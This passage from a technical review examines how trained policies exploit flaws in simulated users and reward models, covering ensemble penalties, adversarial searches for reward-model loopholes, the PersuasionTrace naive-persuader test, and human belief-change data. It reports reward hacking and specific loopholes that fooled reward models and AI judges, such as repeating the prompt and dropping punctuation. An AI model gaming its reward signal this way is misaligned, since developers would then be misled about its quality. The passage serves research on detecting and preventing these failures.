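If three neighbours watched 90%, 60% and 30% of a video and their average distance is 0.2, the reward is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, plus the variety term from DORL.

On KuaiRec the total reward rose to 33.2, compared with 20.5 for DORL. Part of this gain came from two unrelated changes to the network, which raised DORL's own reward to 24.4. A policy trained directly on the test rewards, included to show what is achievable, got 36.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to the better reward estimates and a smaller part to the new penalty. The share of popular categories rose again, to 44.4%, which they consider acceptable as long as it stays below half.

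They also tested both methods on coat and music ratings, where the categories overlap so little that no session ended early. Without early endings, DORL lost most of its advantage. On the coat data it scored 71.4, compared with 71.2 for the method with no penalty and 76.2 for ROLeR. For every dataset except KuaiRec, however, the test rewards came from a model with the same network design as the user models used in training. A mistake typical of that design could appear in both and go unnoticed, so the KuaiRec result is the most convincing of the four.

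The neighbour method is also limited by the logs. It measures distance between users, not between recommendations, so it lowers the reward for an unusual user but would not lower it if an ordinary user received an unusual recommendation, such as 20 notifications a day.

### Ensembles of simulated raters

Developers of chatbots face the same problem when they simulate the people who rate answers. They show human raters pairs of answers, record which answer each rater prefers, and train a *reward model* to predict the choice. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If r is the score, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

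1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If one response scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer it. A reward model is therefore a user simulator trained on human judgements, whereas Williams and colleagues gave their simulated raters written instructions. *Reward hacking*, in which a chatbot raises its score without giving better answers, amounts to exploiting a loophole in the simulator.

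Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far ensembles prevent this. They trained a language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing news summaries that stick to the facts. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change its predictions, so the team also had to pull every model's scores towards zero before they could meaningfully combine them.

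The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they diverged once a chatbot started choosing answers to suit one of them. When two models from different initial training runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Models from the same initial run were more alike and tended to overrate one another's choices. So an ensemble needs members from different initial runs, which is expensive.

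The gains were moderate. In one test, a program generated many summaries of each Reddit post and kept the highest-scoring one. These beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one initial run and 90% with an ensemble from five. Averaging the scores, taking the median and subtracting the standard deviation from the average gave similar results. Thomas Coste and colleagues had reported that same year that ensembles were an effective remedy, but their experiments used artificial preference labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and were less optimistic.

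They then looked for habits that the chatbots had picked up in training despite the ensembles. In the conversation task, about half of the replies were now lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied far more from the original posts. The factual summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors. In each case, chatbots trained on the ensemble changed in the same way as chatbots trained on its members.

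The judge was also vulnerable. For most comparisons, the team used a larger reward model trained on the same human data. A different language model, not trained on those data, revealed more reward hacking.

### Why a shared error goes undetected

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to how ensembles extrapolate. Members often disagree about borderline cases near the data, but far from the data they can all continue the same trend.

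In the notification example, suppose an engineer fits three user models to different parts of the logs. All three are straight lines from a base of 30 minutes, with gains of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 minutes per notification.

| Notifications a day | Three predictions (minutes) | Average | Standard deviation | True use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.5, 50, 50.5 | 50 | 0.4 | 50 |
| 20 | 108, 110, 112 | 110 | 1.6 | 35 |

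The ensemble's prediction for 20 notifications is wrong by 75 minutes, but the standard deviation across its models is under 2 minutes. Subtracting the standard deviation leaves 108.4 minutes, compared with 49.6 for five notifications. Raising λ doesn't help. The penalty has to be about 49 times the standard deviation before 20 notifications scores below five, and at that strength sending none scores highest, although people in the logs who got five used the app more. Adding a hundred more straight-line models wouldn't correct the error, because they would all share the same wrong assumption.

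A fourth model of a different kind would expose the error. Suppose it assumes that use levels off after the fifth notification, and so predicts 50 minutes at 20 notifications. This prediction is also wrong, but it raises the standard deviation from 1.6 to 26. Subtracting one standard deviation still leaves 69 minutes, so the policy still sends 20 notifications. Subtracting two would stop it. The disagreement clearly shows that something is wrong, but the engineer has to guess how many standard deviations to subtract.

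Researchers have since tried to make ensembles use less compute and their members more varied. In its overview of the field, *UMM-RM* (2025) describes reward models that share most of their network and differ only in small added parts, and others that average the parameters of several models into one. More recent designs, called "mixtures of experts", send each prompt to a few specialised parts of the reward model and usually take longer to run. With any of these designs, the members can still make the same mistake.

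The problem may grow as language models take over the role of simulated user. Lin and colleagues reviewed the literature on AI agents in recommendation and found that the share of papers using agents as simulators rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025. They list calibrating such simulators among the unresolved issues. An ensemble of simulated customers that all run on one language model, with different personalities in their prompts, would probably resemble the less varied ensembles of the 2023 experiment, because its members would differ in manner but share any errors in the underlying model.

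### Searching for disagreement

A penalty waits for the policy to stumble on a doubtful answer. In 2025, researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA and Georgia Tech went looking for doubtful answers on purpose. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. The language model earns

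R₁ − λ × R₂

as long as R₁, the score from the model under attack, is above the average for ordinary answers. If it is below, the reward is lower than for any answer that passes. R₂ is the score from the other reward model, and λ is around 10. An answer with R₁ = 1 and R₂ = −1.5 therefore earns 16, while one that gets 1 from both earns −9. A final filter keeps only answers on which the two models differ far more than they do on ordinary ones.

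The unequal weights matter because equal weights let the search find excellent answers that one model merely rates higher than the other does. In a test with an artificial standard of quality, the full method succeeded on 93% of prompts, compared with 16% with equal weights.

The team attacked three leading reward models and found a different loophole in each. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the new answer to an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one.

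| Reward model | Loophole | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human figures are rough because they come from four people and about 50 answers per method, but they make it hard to argue that these high scores reflect unusual tastes. The 24% is the outlier. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that bad answers of this kind may also fool language models that act as judges. The judge and the reward model in that case are both Llama models, so a shared error could explain the result, though the study doesn't test this.

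They also found that disagreement was almost unrelated to quality among ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05), but that greater disagreement went with clearly lower quality among the answers their search had found (−0.70). This suggests that subtracting the disagreement throughout training, as the usual penalty does, mostly adds noise to the scores of normal answers. Large disagreements are informative, but an ordinary policy may seldom produce them until it has already gone wrong.

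To repair the reward models, the team added about 1,000 pairs to the human data and trained the models again. In each pair, an ordinary answer was marked as preferred and an answer the attack had found was marked as rejected. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Chatbots could then train for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, though their best performance improved only a little. The procedure needs about three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding many more pairs made the results worse, probably because the answers the attack found were too similar to one another.

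The program treats an answer as bad if the two models disagree strongly about it, and no person checks those 1,000 labels. In the attacks on the large reward models, human judges did not prefer the ordinary answer in up to a fifth of cases. Labeling such answers as rejected will sometimes train the reward model to give low scores to unusual answers that real people accept, which repeats the error of discarding true responses.

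The same search could be run on simulated users. In the chatbot study by Williams and colleagues, Llama rated the political answers. A researcher could train a chatbot to find answers that Llama rates highly and GPT-4o-mini rates low, and then show those answers to people. This would go further than the simpler check in *LOGIGEN*, which ran a finished policy on a second simulator and so could find only the differences that policy happened to produce.

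But the search finds an answer only if the second model gives it a low score, so, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, it can miss an answer that every reward model overrates. In the formula, an answer with a score of 2 from both models gets a reward of 2 − 20 = −18, so training steers away from answers that exploit a shared error. The search would not find the long, padded summaries that every member of the 2023 ensembles encouraged. When the attack stops working after two rounds, it can no longer find answers on which the two reward models disagree, but both may still overrate padding.

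## Testing simulated listeners with a persuader that only repeats its claim

A researcher can write a bad policy by hand, one that should score close to zero with people, and test it on the simulator instead of searching for answers on which two models disagree. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) did this for persuasion in *PersuasionTrace*, a platform for studying how beliefs change during a conversation with a language model.

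In each conversation, a persuader argues for or against a proposition, such as "Students should have to wear school uniforms". After every message, the listener reports how much they agree with the proposition, from 0 to 1. The persuader is usually OpenAI's GPT-5, and in most experiments it sends four messages. The listener can be a person or a program.

### Three simulated listeners

The simplest listener is a language model prompted to reply as the participant and then report its current agreement with the proposition as a number. Another listener gets nearly the same prompt, plus a short list of related beliefs, and must also report its agreement with each of them. The prompt doesn't explain how the beliefs bear on the proposition, so the model has to keep its numbers consistent on its own.

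The third listener keeps its beliefs outside the language model, in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose nodes are statements that may be true or false. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probability of the second, and a table at each node gives the exact probabilities. In the network for "Social media are making people stupid", one node states that constant use of algorithmic feeds shortens attention spans. An arrow leads from it to the statement that short attention spans and misinformation impair people's thinking, and another leads from there to the proposition. An argument about attention spans can therefore change the listener's view of social media without mentioning stupidity.

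Moore and colleagues built the networks with language models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote four related beliefs for each proposition and drew the arrows. A smaller model then estimated how likely a randomly selected American adult would be to give each of the 32 possible combinations of true and false answers. The probability tables come from those estimates, not directly from surveys of real people.

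Each turn of the conversation has three steps:

1. A language model splits the persuader's message into at most five arguments. For each one, it estimates which beliefs the argument bears on, whether it helps the persuader's case, and how far it appeals to reason, emotion or the speaker's authority.
2. A formula updates the beliefs. An argument that helps the persuader multiplies the odds of the belief it targets by 1 + f × u, and one that hurts the persuader's case divides them by 1 + f × |u|. Here f is the argument's force and relevance combined, and u is its direction, from −1 to 1.
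3. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

Suppose an argument for the proposition has f = 0.5 and u = 0.8 (invented values). It multiplies the odds by 1.4, raising a listener's agreement from 50% to 58%, or from 3% to about 4%. The language model interprets the message and words the reply, but it doesn't set the new belief.

### Three tests without human listeners

The *naive persuader* sends one sentence every turn. It says "This proposition is true", followed by the proposition, or "This proposition is false" when it has to argue the other side. Moore and colleagues compared it with GPT-5 on 27 propositions, with five ranges of starting belief, and calculated

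naive excess = average movement with the naive persuader − average movement with GPT-5

for matching propositions, sides and starting beliefs. If GPT-5 moves a listener by 0.20 on average and the naive persuader moves it by 0.05, the naive excess is −0.15. A positive number means that bare assertion moved the listener further than GPT-5's arguments did.

Another test looks for listeners that are easier to move in one direction. GPT-5 argues for a proposition to a listener that starts at, say, 0.01, and against it to a listener that starts at 0.99. The measure is the difference between the two movements, averaged over 54 such pairs.

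Finally, Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders by how far they moved each listener towards their side. One was the naive persuader, and the others were language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Alibaba. Each persuader had 405 conversations with each listener.

| Listener | Naive excess | Gap between arguing for and against | Rank of the naive persuader out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
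| Plain language model | +0.076 | 0.154 | 2nd |
| Language model with related beliefs | +0.098 | 0.236 | 1st |
| Bayesian network | −0.069 | 0.077 | 6th |

### What the naive persuader exposed

Both language-model listeners changed their beliefs more when a naive persuader repeated one sentence than when GPT-5 made arguments. In the most extreme example, a plain listener's belief in the proposition "Governments should have the right to censor the Internet" started at 0.03 and stayed there through a conversation with GPT-5, but rose to 0.92 with the naive persuader.

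Moore and colleagues selected that case as a bad one, and its excess of 0.89 is nearly twelve times the plain listener's average of 0.076. The average doesn't show how common such cases are. A dozen flips of this size among 135 matched conversations would account for all of it, and so would a shift of 0.076 in every conversation. A small bias everywhere distorts a measurement, whereas a policy in training would learn to look for occasional flips of 0.89.

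It's also unclear what happened in the censorship case. The published description labels the persuader as opposing the proposition. If so, and if the figures show agreement with the proposition, the listener heard four times that the claim was false and ended up believing it. That looks more like confusion about which statement it was rating than gullibility. Naive excess can't distinguish the two because it measures only the size of the movement, not its direction. But the ranking does count direction, and the naive persuader came first and second in it, so confusion can't be the main explanation.

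Moore and colleagues don't test why a language model would give in to an assertion but resist an argument. A reasoned case may give the model something to rebut, while the model may treat a flat statement as information supplied by the person running the conversation. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) describes models that struggle to balance gullibility towards misinformation with resistance to valid corrections. Because models can also resist when they should change their minds, making a simulated listener more stubborn across the board would not make it more human.

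The related beliefs in the prompt didn't help either. The listener that had them did worse than the plain one on all three measures.

The Bayesian network resisted the naive persuader largely because its designers built it to. The prompt for the first step defines an appeal to reason in a way that excludes mere assertion, and tells the model to return an empty list if a message contains no arguments. "This proposition is true" should then get a force near zero, so the formula barely changes the belief. Moore and colleagues have shown that the mechanism works as they intended, but not that people ignore assertions to the same extent.

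The network may have its own loophole, which a persuader that sends one sentence per turn would never expose. The published formula does not discount an argument the listener has already heard. If each argument multiplied the odds by 1.4, four messages with five arguments each would multiply them by more than 800, raising the listener's probability from 0.03 to 0.96. The 1.4 is invented, and the language model might rate later arguments as weaker, but a policy trained on this listener would be rewarded for sending short messages packed with arguments. The naive persuader tests for one known weakness. Finding others would take a search like the one that Bukharin and colleagues ran on reward models.

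### Arguing for and against

The proposition "Felons should regain the right to vote" is one example of the gap between arguing for and against. The listener with related beliefs went from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued in favour, but stayed at 0.99 when it started there and GPT-5 argued against. This fits earlier findings, which Moore and colleagues cite, that language models are sometimes easier to persuade towards liberal positions than away from them.

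A persuasive model trained on such a listener would appear very good at promoting some causes and very bad at opposing them, and the difference would come from the listener. But the test has no human benchmark, and real people are unlikely to be equally easy to persuade in both directions. Some propositions have better arguments on one side, and people who are certain of one thing may be harder to persuade than people who are certain of the opposite.

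The measure also favours listeners that hardly move, since a listener whose belief never changed would score a perfect 0. Moore and colleagues took 2,700 starting states of the network listener and asked how strong an argument would have to be to move its belief by 0.1 towards the other side. In 344 of them (about 13%), either no related belief offered a way to do this or the argument needed was stronger than their cap. Some people are immovable on some subjects, but if the network is immovable too often, an auditor who relies on it will miss persuasion that works on real people, which is the error of discarding true responses.

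### A different listener, a different winner

The rankings matter most to someone who trains a policy. The naive persuader ranks first with one listener and last with another, and this kind of reversal makes a simulator exploitable. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much worse with the network than with the language-model listeners. An engineer who trained a persuader on the listener with related beliefs would reward it for giving up on arguments.

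A reversal between two simulators shows that at least one is wrong, but choosing between them takes a judgement about people. That judgement seems easy here, since few readers will believe that repeating a sentence four times is more persuasive than five of the strongest language models available. It is harder in the middle of the ranking, where intuition is no help if two listeners disagree about whether Gemini or Claude is more persuasive.

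Some researchers avoid the failures of simulated listeners by not measuring belief at all. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from FAR.AI, describes an evaluation that records whether a model tries to persuade someone of a harmful idea, regardless of the attempt's effect. The conversation still takes place between two simulated agents, so the other agent's replies could affect how often the model tries. The count of attempts also doesn't show whether any of them would work.

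### Comparisons with people

Moore and colleagues also compared the listeners with people in two ways. In one, a language model read conversations and scored from 0 to 100 how human the listener seemed. The network listener scored 81, people scored 80 and the language-model listeners scored 64.

The judge saw the listener's messages and its reported beliefs after each turn, so it could penalise sudden jumps. The gap between 64 and 80 therefore probably reflects a real difference. The score of 81 deserves less weight because the judge's prompt asks for plausible hesitation, variability and commitment, and a simulated listener can match a language model's idea of those as well as a person can, or better. The choice of judge can also matter a good deal, as it did in the attacks on reward models. A panel of people reading the same conversations would be a better test, but Moore and colleagues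 don't report one.

The other comparison doesn't need a judge. In 84 conversations about whether social media are making people stupid, people rated the related beliefs as well as the proposition. Moore and colleagues started each simulated listener from the same beliefs as a real participant, ran the conversation three times, and compared the outcomes with those of people who started in a similar position. The error is the average of the differences in the final belief about the proposition, the final related beliefs, and how much the related beliefs changed.

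The network had an error of 0.1429, compared with 0.1450 for the language model with related beliefs and 0.1454 for the plain language model. These errors differ by at most a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal because the sample is small and covers a single proposition.

The reference figure for people was the worst, at 0.1507, meaning that a simulated listener predicted a person's outcome slightly better than another person's outcome did. This can happen because people vary. Suppose three people end up at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Predicting 0.5 for everyone is wrong by 0.2 on average, whereas using one person's result to predict another's is wrong by 0.4. A listener can therefore do well on this measure by staying close to the average, but such a listener is of little use for learning how the most persuadable people respond.

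The simulated listeners are nearly indistinguishable when a competent persuader talks to them about social media, but they differ sharply when the persuader only repeats its claim. Ordinary accuracy checks missed errors in the robot simulators in the same way. A developer who checked only the replay error could reasonably have picked the plain language model, since it is by far the simplest to build.

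### How far repetition moves real people

Moore and colleagues report 255 conversations with human listeners in five groups, none of which faced the naive persuader. The closest comparison is a control group of nine, who chatted about unrelated subjects such as whether dogs are better than cats. The claim that the language-model listeners overreact therefore depends on an assumption stated in the paper: "Simply restating the proposition is not persuasion."

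People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of obscure claims, do something else for a while, and then rate the truth of a second list that mixes old claims with new ones.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies in this field to report larger effects, it estimated that repetition raises perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, this puts the average repeated statement above about 64% of new ones. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) found an average truth rating of 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones, and the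 effect appeared at every interval tested, from no delay to a month. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times, and perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

Disagreeing with a claim doesn't fully protect people from the effect of repetition. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that the effect also occurs in people who hold the opposite view.

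So a realistic listener should probably move a little for the naive persuader. How much depends on how the simulated conversations differ from the usual experiment. PersuasionTrace asks listeners for their belief after every message. Ye and colleagues found that when people judged a statement's truth the first time they saw it, the effect of repetition was only 0.10, which is not clearly different from zero, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. When cues at first exposure marked statements as false, such as an unreliable source, people tended to rate repeated statements as less true than new ones. A listener who knows that the other side is trying to persuade them may treat every claim as if it came with such a cue.

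The propositions are also opinions, and the evidence that repetition makes opinions seem more truthful is mixed. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, ran three experiments with 552 people. In the first, participants sorted statements into facts and opinions and later rated how truthful they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Repetition raised the rating of false factual statements from 3.84 to 4.33 and that of true ones from 5.09 to 5.25. It didn't raise the rating of opinions, which was 3.93 for repeated ones and 3.99 for new ones, and the rating fell to 3.78 for opinions that participants had correctly recognised as opinions. But in the third experiment, where participants only sorted the statements by topic, repetition raised the ratings of opinions too. It seems to matter whether people think of a statement as somebody's opinion when they first read it, as a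 listener in a debate about school uniforms presumably does.

As a rough comparison, the rise from 3.84 to 4.33 is about 8 points if the scale is stretched to run from 0 to 100, and the rise for true statements is under 3. Nothing in this literature comes near a jump from 3 to 92. The average is less clear-cut. The plain listener's excess of 0.076 means that it moved 7.6 points further for the naive persuader than for GPT-5. People might move nearly 7.6 points from repetition alone under favourable conditions. But their naive excess would be positive only if GPT-5's arguments moved them less than repetition does, and in the same study people moved significantly further with GPT-5 than in the control conversations. The human figure is therefore probably negative, like the network's, but whether it is close to −0.069 is unknown.

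These experiments also differ from the naive persuader test in a way that arithmetic can't correct. Their participants encountered a claim again in a list, whereas the naive persuader repeats it to someone who has just replied. Repetition in a conversation might work through familiarity, or it might annoy people into moving away from the claim. Naive excess doesn't account for direction, so people who moved away would also count as responsive.

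Testing the naive persuader on people would be cheap. Moore and colleagues paid participants $2.50 per text conversation, so 135 people could face it for about $340 plus fees. The experiment would also raise fewer ethical concerns than testing harmful therapy replies on patients, because the persuader only states a position on a subject like school uniforms. The experimenters couldn't assign starting beliefs to people as they can to simulated listeners, but they could match participants on the beliefs they arrive with. They should record the direction and size of each shift, and look at individual results as well as the average. If one person in a hundred really does move from 0.03 to 0.92, a filter that rejects every such shift would discard real responses.

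## How far real people move: limits for simulated belief change and engagement

Limits on simulated belief change have to be based on how far real people move when someone argues with them. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) measures this and also simulates each participant, so its data show where simulated movement goes wrong.

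### 391 people and their simulated copies

The study recruited 391 people in the UK through Prolific, a site where researchers find paid participants. Each person rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three comments from a Reddit forum whose users ask others to change their view, and rated the statement again. They each did this for three topics (universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic), which produced 1,173 pairs of ratings.

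Six language models then simulated every participant on every topic. Each model received the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and actual first rating, along with the same comments the person had read, and predicted the second rating.

| Model | Average difference, person minus copy | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
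| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The middle column shows whether a model's copies lean in one direction. Only Llama's lean is statistically significant after correcting for the six models tested. GPT-5 Mini's copies have almost no lean, yet its errors are the second largest because it overshoots for some people and undershoots for others.

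The scale has only four points, so these errors are large. A good baseline would be a copy that ignores the comments and repeats the person's first rating. Its average error would equal the average change among the real participants, and a model that can't beat this baseline has learned nothing useful about persuasion. Pohl and colleagues released their data, so anyone can run the comparison.

People also kept their first rating more often than the models did, but moved further when they changed it. The size of people's changes had a standard deviation of 0.87 points, significantly higher than for any model.

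A limit on the size of each change would miss this fault. In an invented example, two people in ten move by two points and the rest don't move, while five of their ten simulated copies move by one point. A two-point limit flags nothing, because every simulated change is smaller than the real ones. But the simulation contains five persuadable users instead of two, and a policy would be rewarded for moving three simulated users whose real counterparts would not move. The limits should therefore also cover the share of users who move at all.

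The copies depended heavily on the true first rating. When the models had to guess it from the other information, all six guessed too few strong opinions, and their second ratings then differed significantly from the human ones. Removing the demographic details and personality scores while keeping the true first rating made no consistent difference in the three models tested this way. Many simulations give each simulated person an age, a job and a personality, but a random opinion.

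Even when given the true first rating, the models failed to identify which comments had convinced people. Their rankings had a correlation of between −0.04 and 0.02 with the participants'. A copy can therefore get close to the right number for reasons unrelated to the person's, and a policy trained on it would learn the wrong lessons about which arguments work. The comments are also public, so the models may have seen them in training, perhaps along with people's reactions, which would make the copies look better than they are.

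### Which replies change a mind

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on real disputes from the same forum, where posters mark replies that have changed their view. The models were given 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had earned the mark and one that had not, and told to judge as if they were the poster. They were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing.

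By design, half of the replies had succeeded. The error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of them and GLM-4.7 only about a third. A limit on how often simulated users change their minds would flag both models, but it would not flag MiniMax-M2.5, which accepted exactly half of the replies and still got 43.5% of its judgements wrong.

The models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post, but people were more often persuaded by replies that added something new. A policy trained on these simulated users would learn to echo them. The models also agreed with one another much more than with people, so even a unanimous ensemble could be wrong. The human labels are also imperfect, since a poster may change their mind without saying so, but that can hardly explain error rates this close to chance.

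### The mean, two standard deviations or a percentile

For PersuasionTrace, Moore and colleagues also used a clustering program to sort 84 of their human conversations into two groups by how belief changed during the conversation. The 44 people in one group ended up on average 0.04 closer to the persuader's side, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 40 in the other moved by 0.44, mostly early in the conversation, then drifted part of the way back.

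The average over all 84 is about 0.23, which is not typical of either group. The two groups may not be two kinds of people, though, because a clustering program told to find two groups will find two even in data that vary smoothly. Moore and colleagues say the amount of movement largely drove the split.

A researcher could turn such data into a limit in several ways. The published figures don't include the spread within each group, so the table assumes normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.10 for the people who barely moved and 0.20 for the others. The 95th percentile is the value that 95% of people fall below.

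| Rule | Limit | Share of real listeners beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.23 | 42% |
| 95th percentile | 0.69 | 5% |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 0.73 | 3% |
| 99th percentile | 0.84 | 1% |

The mean doesn't work as a limit because it rejects most of the people who were persuaded. Adding two standard deviations works tolerably here only because so many people moved. Suppose instead that one person in twenty moves by 0.8 and nobody else moves. The mean is then 0.04 and the standard deviation 0.17, so the limit is 0.39, which rejects everyone who moved. Real movement may well be lopsided in this way, since people in the study by Pohl and colleagues tended to either stay put or move a long way.

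Using a percentile requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does require a large sample. In a sample of 84, the 99th percentile depends almost entirely on the one or two people who moved most. If one person in a hundred moves further than some limit, a sample of that size has a 43% chance of including no such person.

Larger trials show the extremes more clearly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. The first of their four experiments had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

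The average shifts are similar, but large shifts were more common among people who heard arguments against the theory. Of that group, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. A 40-point limit would therefore reject real people more than twice as often in one direction as in the other. Rejecting 5% of real people in each direction requires two different limits, and a simulated listener that moves equally far both ways isn't necessarily more realistic.

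One participant in the second experiment began at 49 on the claim that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. After talking to an ordinary GPT-4o that argued for the claim, the participant was at 99. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered this to 10. That 89-point fall is as large as the jump a simulated listener made when the naive persuader repeated one sentence to it. But the participant had a good reason to abandon the belief, having just learned that the earlier chatbot had made things up. A limit on size alone can't separate the two cases, so the limit has to specify what the person heard.

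The limit should also depend on the starting belief. Someone who starts at 0.5 can move by at most 0.5, so a limit of 0.73 would never flag them, even if every simulated user who started there ended in total agreement. Researchers can set a separate limit for each band of starting belief, although each band then has fewer people. The participants in the conspiracy study all started out unsure, with an average belief of 55, so their movements are weak evidence of how far committed believers or sceptics would move.

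### Stronger persuaders move people further

The limits also depend on who is persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders on ten UK policy questions. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The effects below are the average shift in agreement minus the average shift among people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

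| Persuader | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

A limit of 9.7 points, based on the best human persuaders, would have excluded the AI result as unrealistic, although real people did move that far. The AI's messages were much longer than the debaters', and it answered within a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to about 50 words and delayed its replies by about 90 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters. Limits for simulated users talking to a chatbot should therefore come from real people who talked to a chatbot with similar message length and reply speed.

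A bound like this can also go out of date. In the conspiracy study, GPT-4o with its normal safeguards raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory. In a later experiment with different participants, Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 23.2 points.

Results from real people can also look unrealistic. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. A researcher who saw nearly half of simulated opponents switch sides in 15 minutes might well discard the simulator. The percentages are high partly because a move in support from 45 to 55 counts as switching sides.

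These are group averages, so a researcher should compare them with the average of a simulated population, not use them as limits for individuals. An average of 13 points can come from everyone moving 13 points, or from one person in five moving 65 and the rest not moving. If a simulator passes this check, the researcher should still compare it with the individual percentiles and the share of real people who don't move.

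### Limits on time and use

No real person can use a product for more than 24 hours a day, but as the notification example showed, a policy can settle on usage just below that limit. Researchers can set a tighter limit from usage records by taking a high percentile of real people's daily minutes and flagging simulated users who exceed it.

Suppose the records cover 10,000 users. The 99.9th percentile depends on the ten heaviest, and if three of them left a video running overnight, the limit reflects how long their devices ran rather than how long they watched. The records also describe people under the old policy. If nobody ever received more than five notifications a day, the heaviest users in the logs might reach six hours. A new policy that kept some real people for eight hours would look like a simulator loophole. A limit drawn from human persuaders has the same problem when applied to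 AI persuaders.

Some simulators build a limit into the user. RecSim, Google's platform for simulating recommender systems, gives each simulated user a budget that watching uses up. *A Load Balanced Recommendation Approach* (2021), which tests a recommender on RecSim, explains that each item a user consumes can also replenish the budget. Replenishing it makes sense because people do stay longer when they enjoy what they see, but it also gives the recommender a way around the limit.

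Suppose a user starts with 200 minutes and every video lasts 4 minutes (invented figures). If each video gives back g minutes, the total viewing time is

200 × 4 / (4 − g)

With no refund, the session lasts 200 minutes. A refund of 2 minutes per video extends it to 400 minutes, and a refund of 3.5 minutes extends it to 1,600, which is more than a day. With a refund of 4 minutes, the session never ends. A policy that learns which videos bring the largest refunds will push the session towards that point, so the simulator needs a second limit that no video can raise.

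The size of the budget also needs a basis. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises RecSim's user model as too simple and says that, without enough data, the distributions from which it draws simulated users are unlikely to be accurate. If a designer guesses the budget, it limits the policy to that designer's idea of a heavy user.

### Small steps and implausible totals

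A limit on each response can be correct and still allow an absurd total. Suppose a simulator accepts any session of up to an hour, which is an ordinary length. It would then accept 25 one-hour sessions in a single day. A daily limit of 14 hours rules that out, but it still allows a user who spends 14 hours in the app every day for a year.

Beliefs and tastes can creep in the same way. *RecSim NG* (2021), on a later version of the platform, gives an example in which a user's interests shift after each item:

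new interest = old interest + s × (item − old interest) + random noise

Here s depends on the user's sensitivity and the quality of the item. If s is 0.05, a good item closes 5% of the gap between the user's interests and the item. No single step looks suspicious, but if the policy keeps showing similar items, half of the gap is gone after 14 items and 90% after 45.

Random changes largely cancel out. Fifty steps of 0.01 in random directions typically leave a belief about 0.07 from where it started, while fifty steps in the same direction move it by 0.5. A policy rewarded for changing the belief will learn to push it in the same direction at each step, so a limit that is adequate for random variation is too loose for a trained policy.

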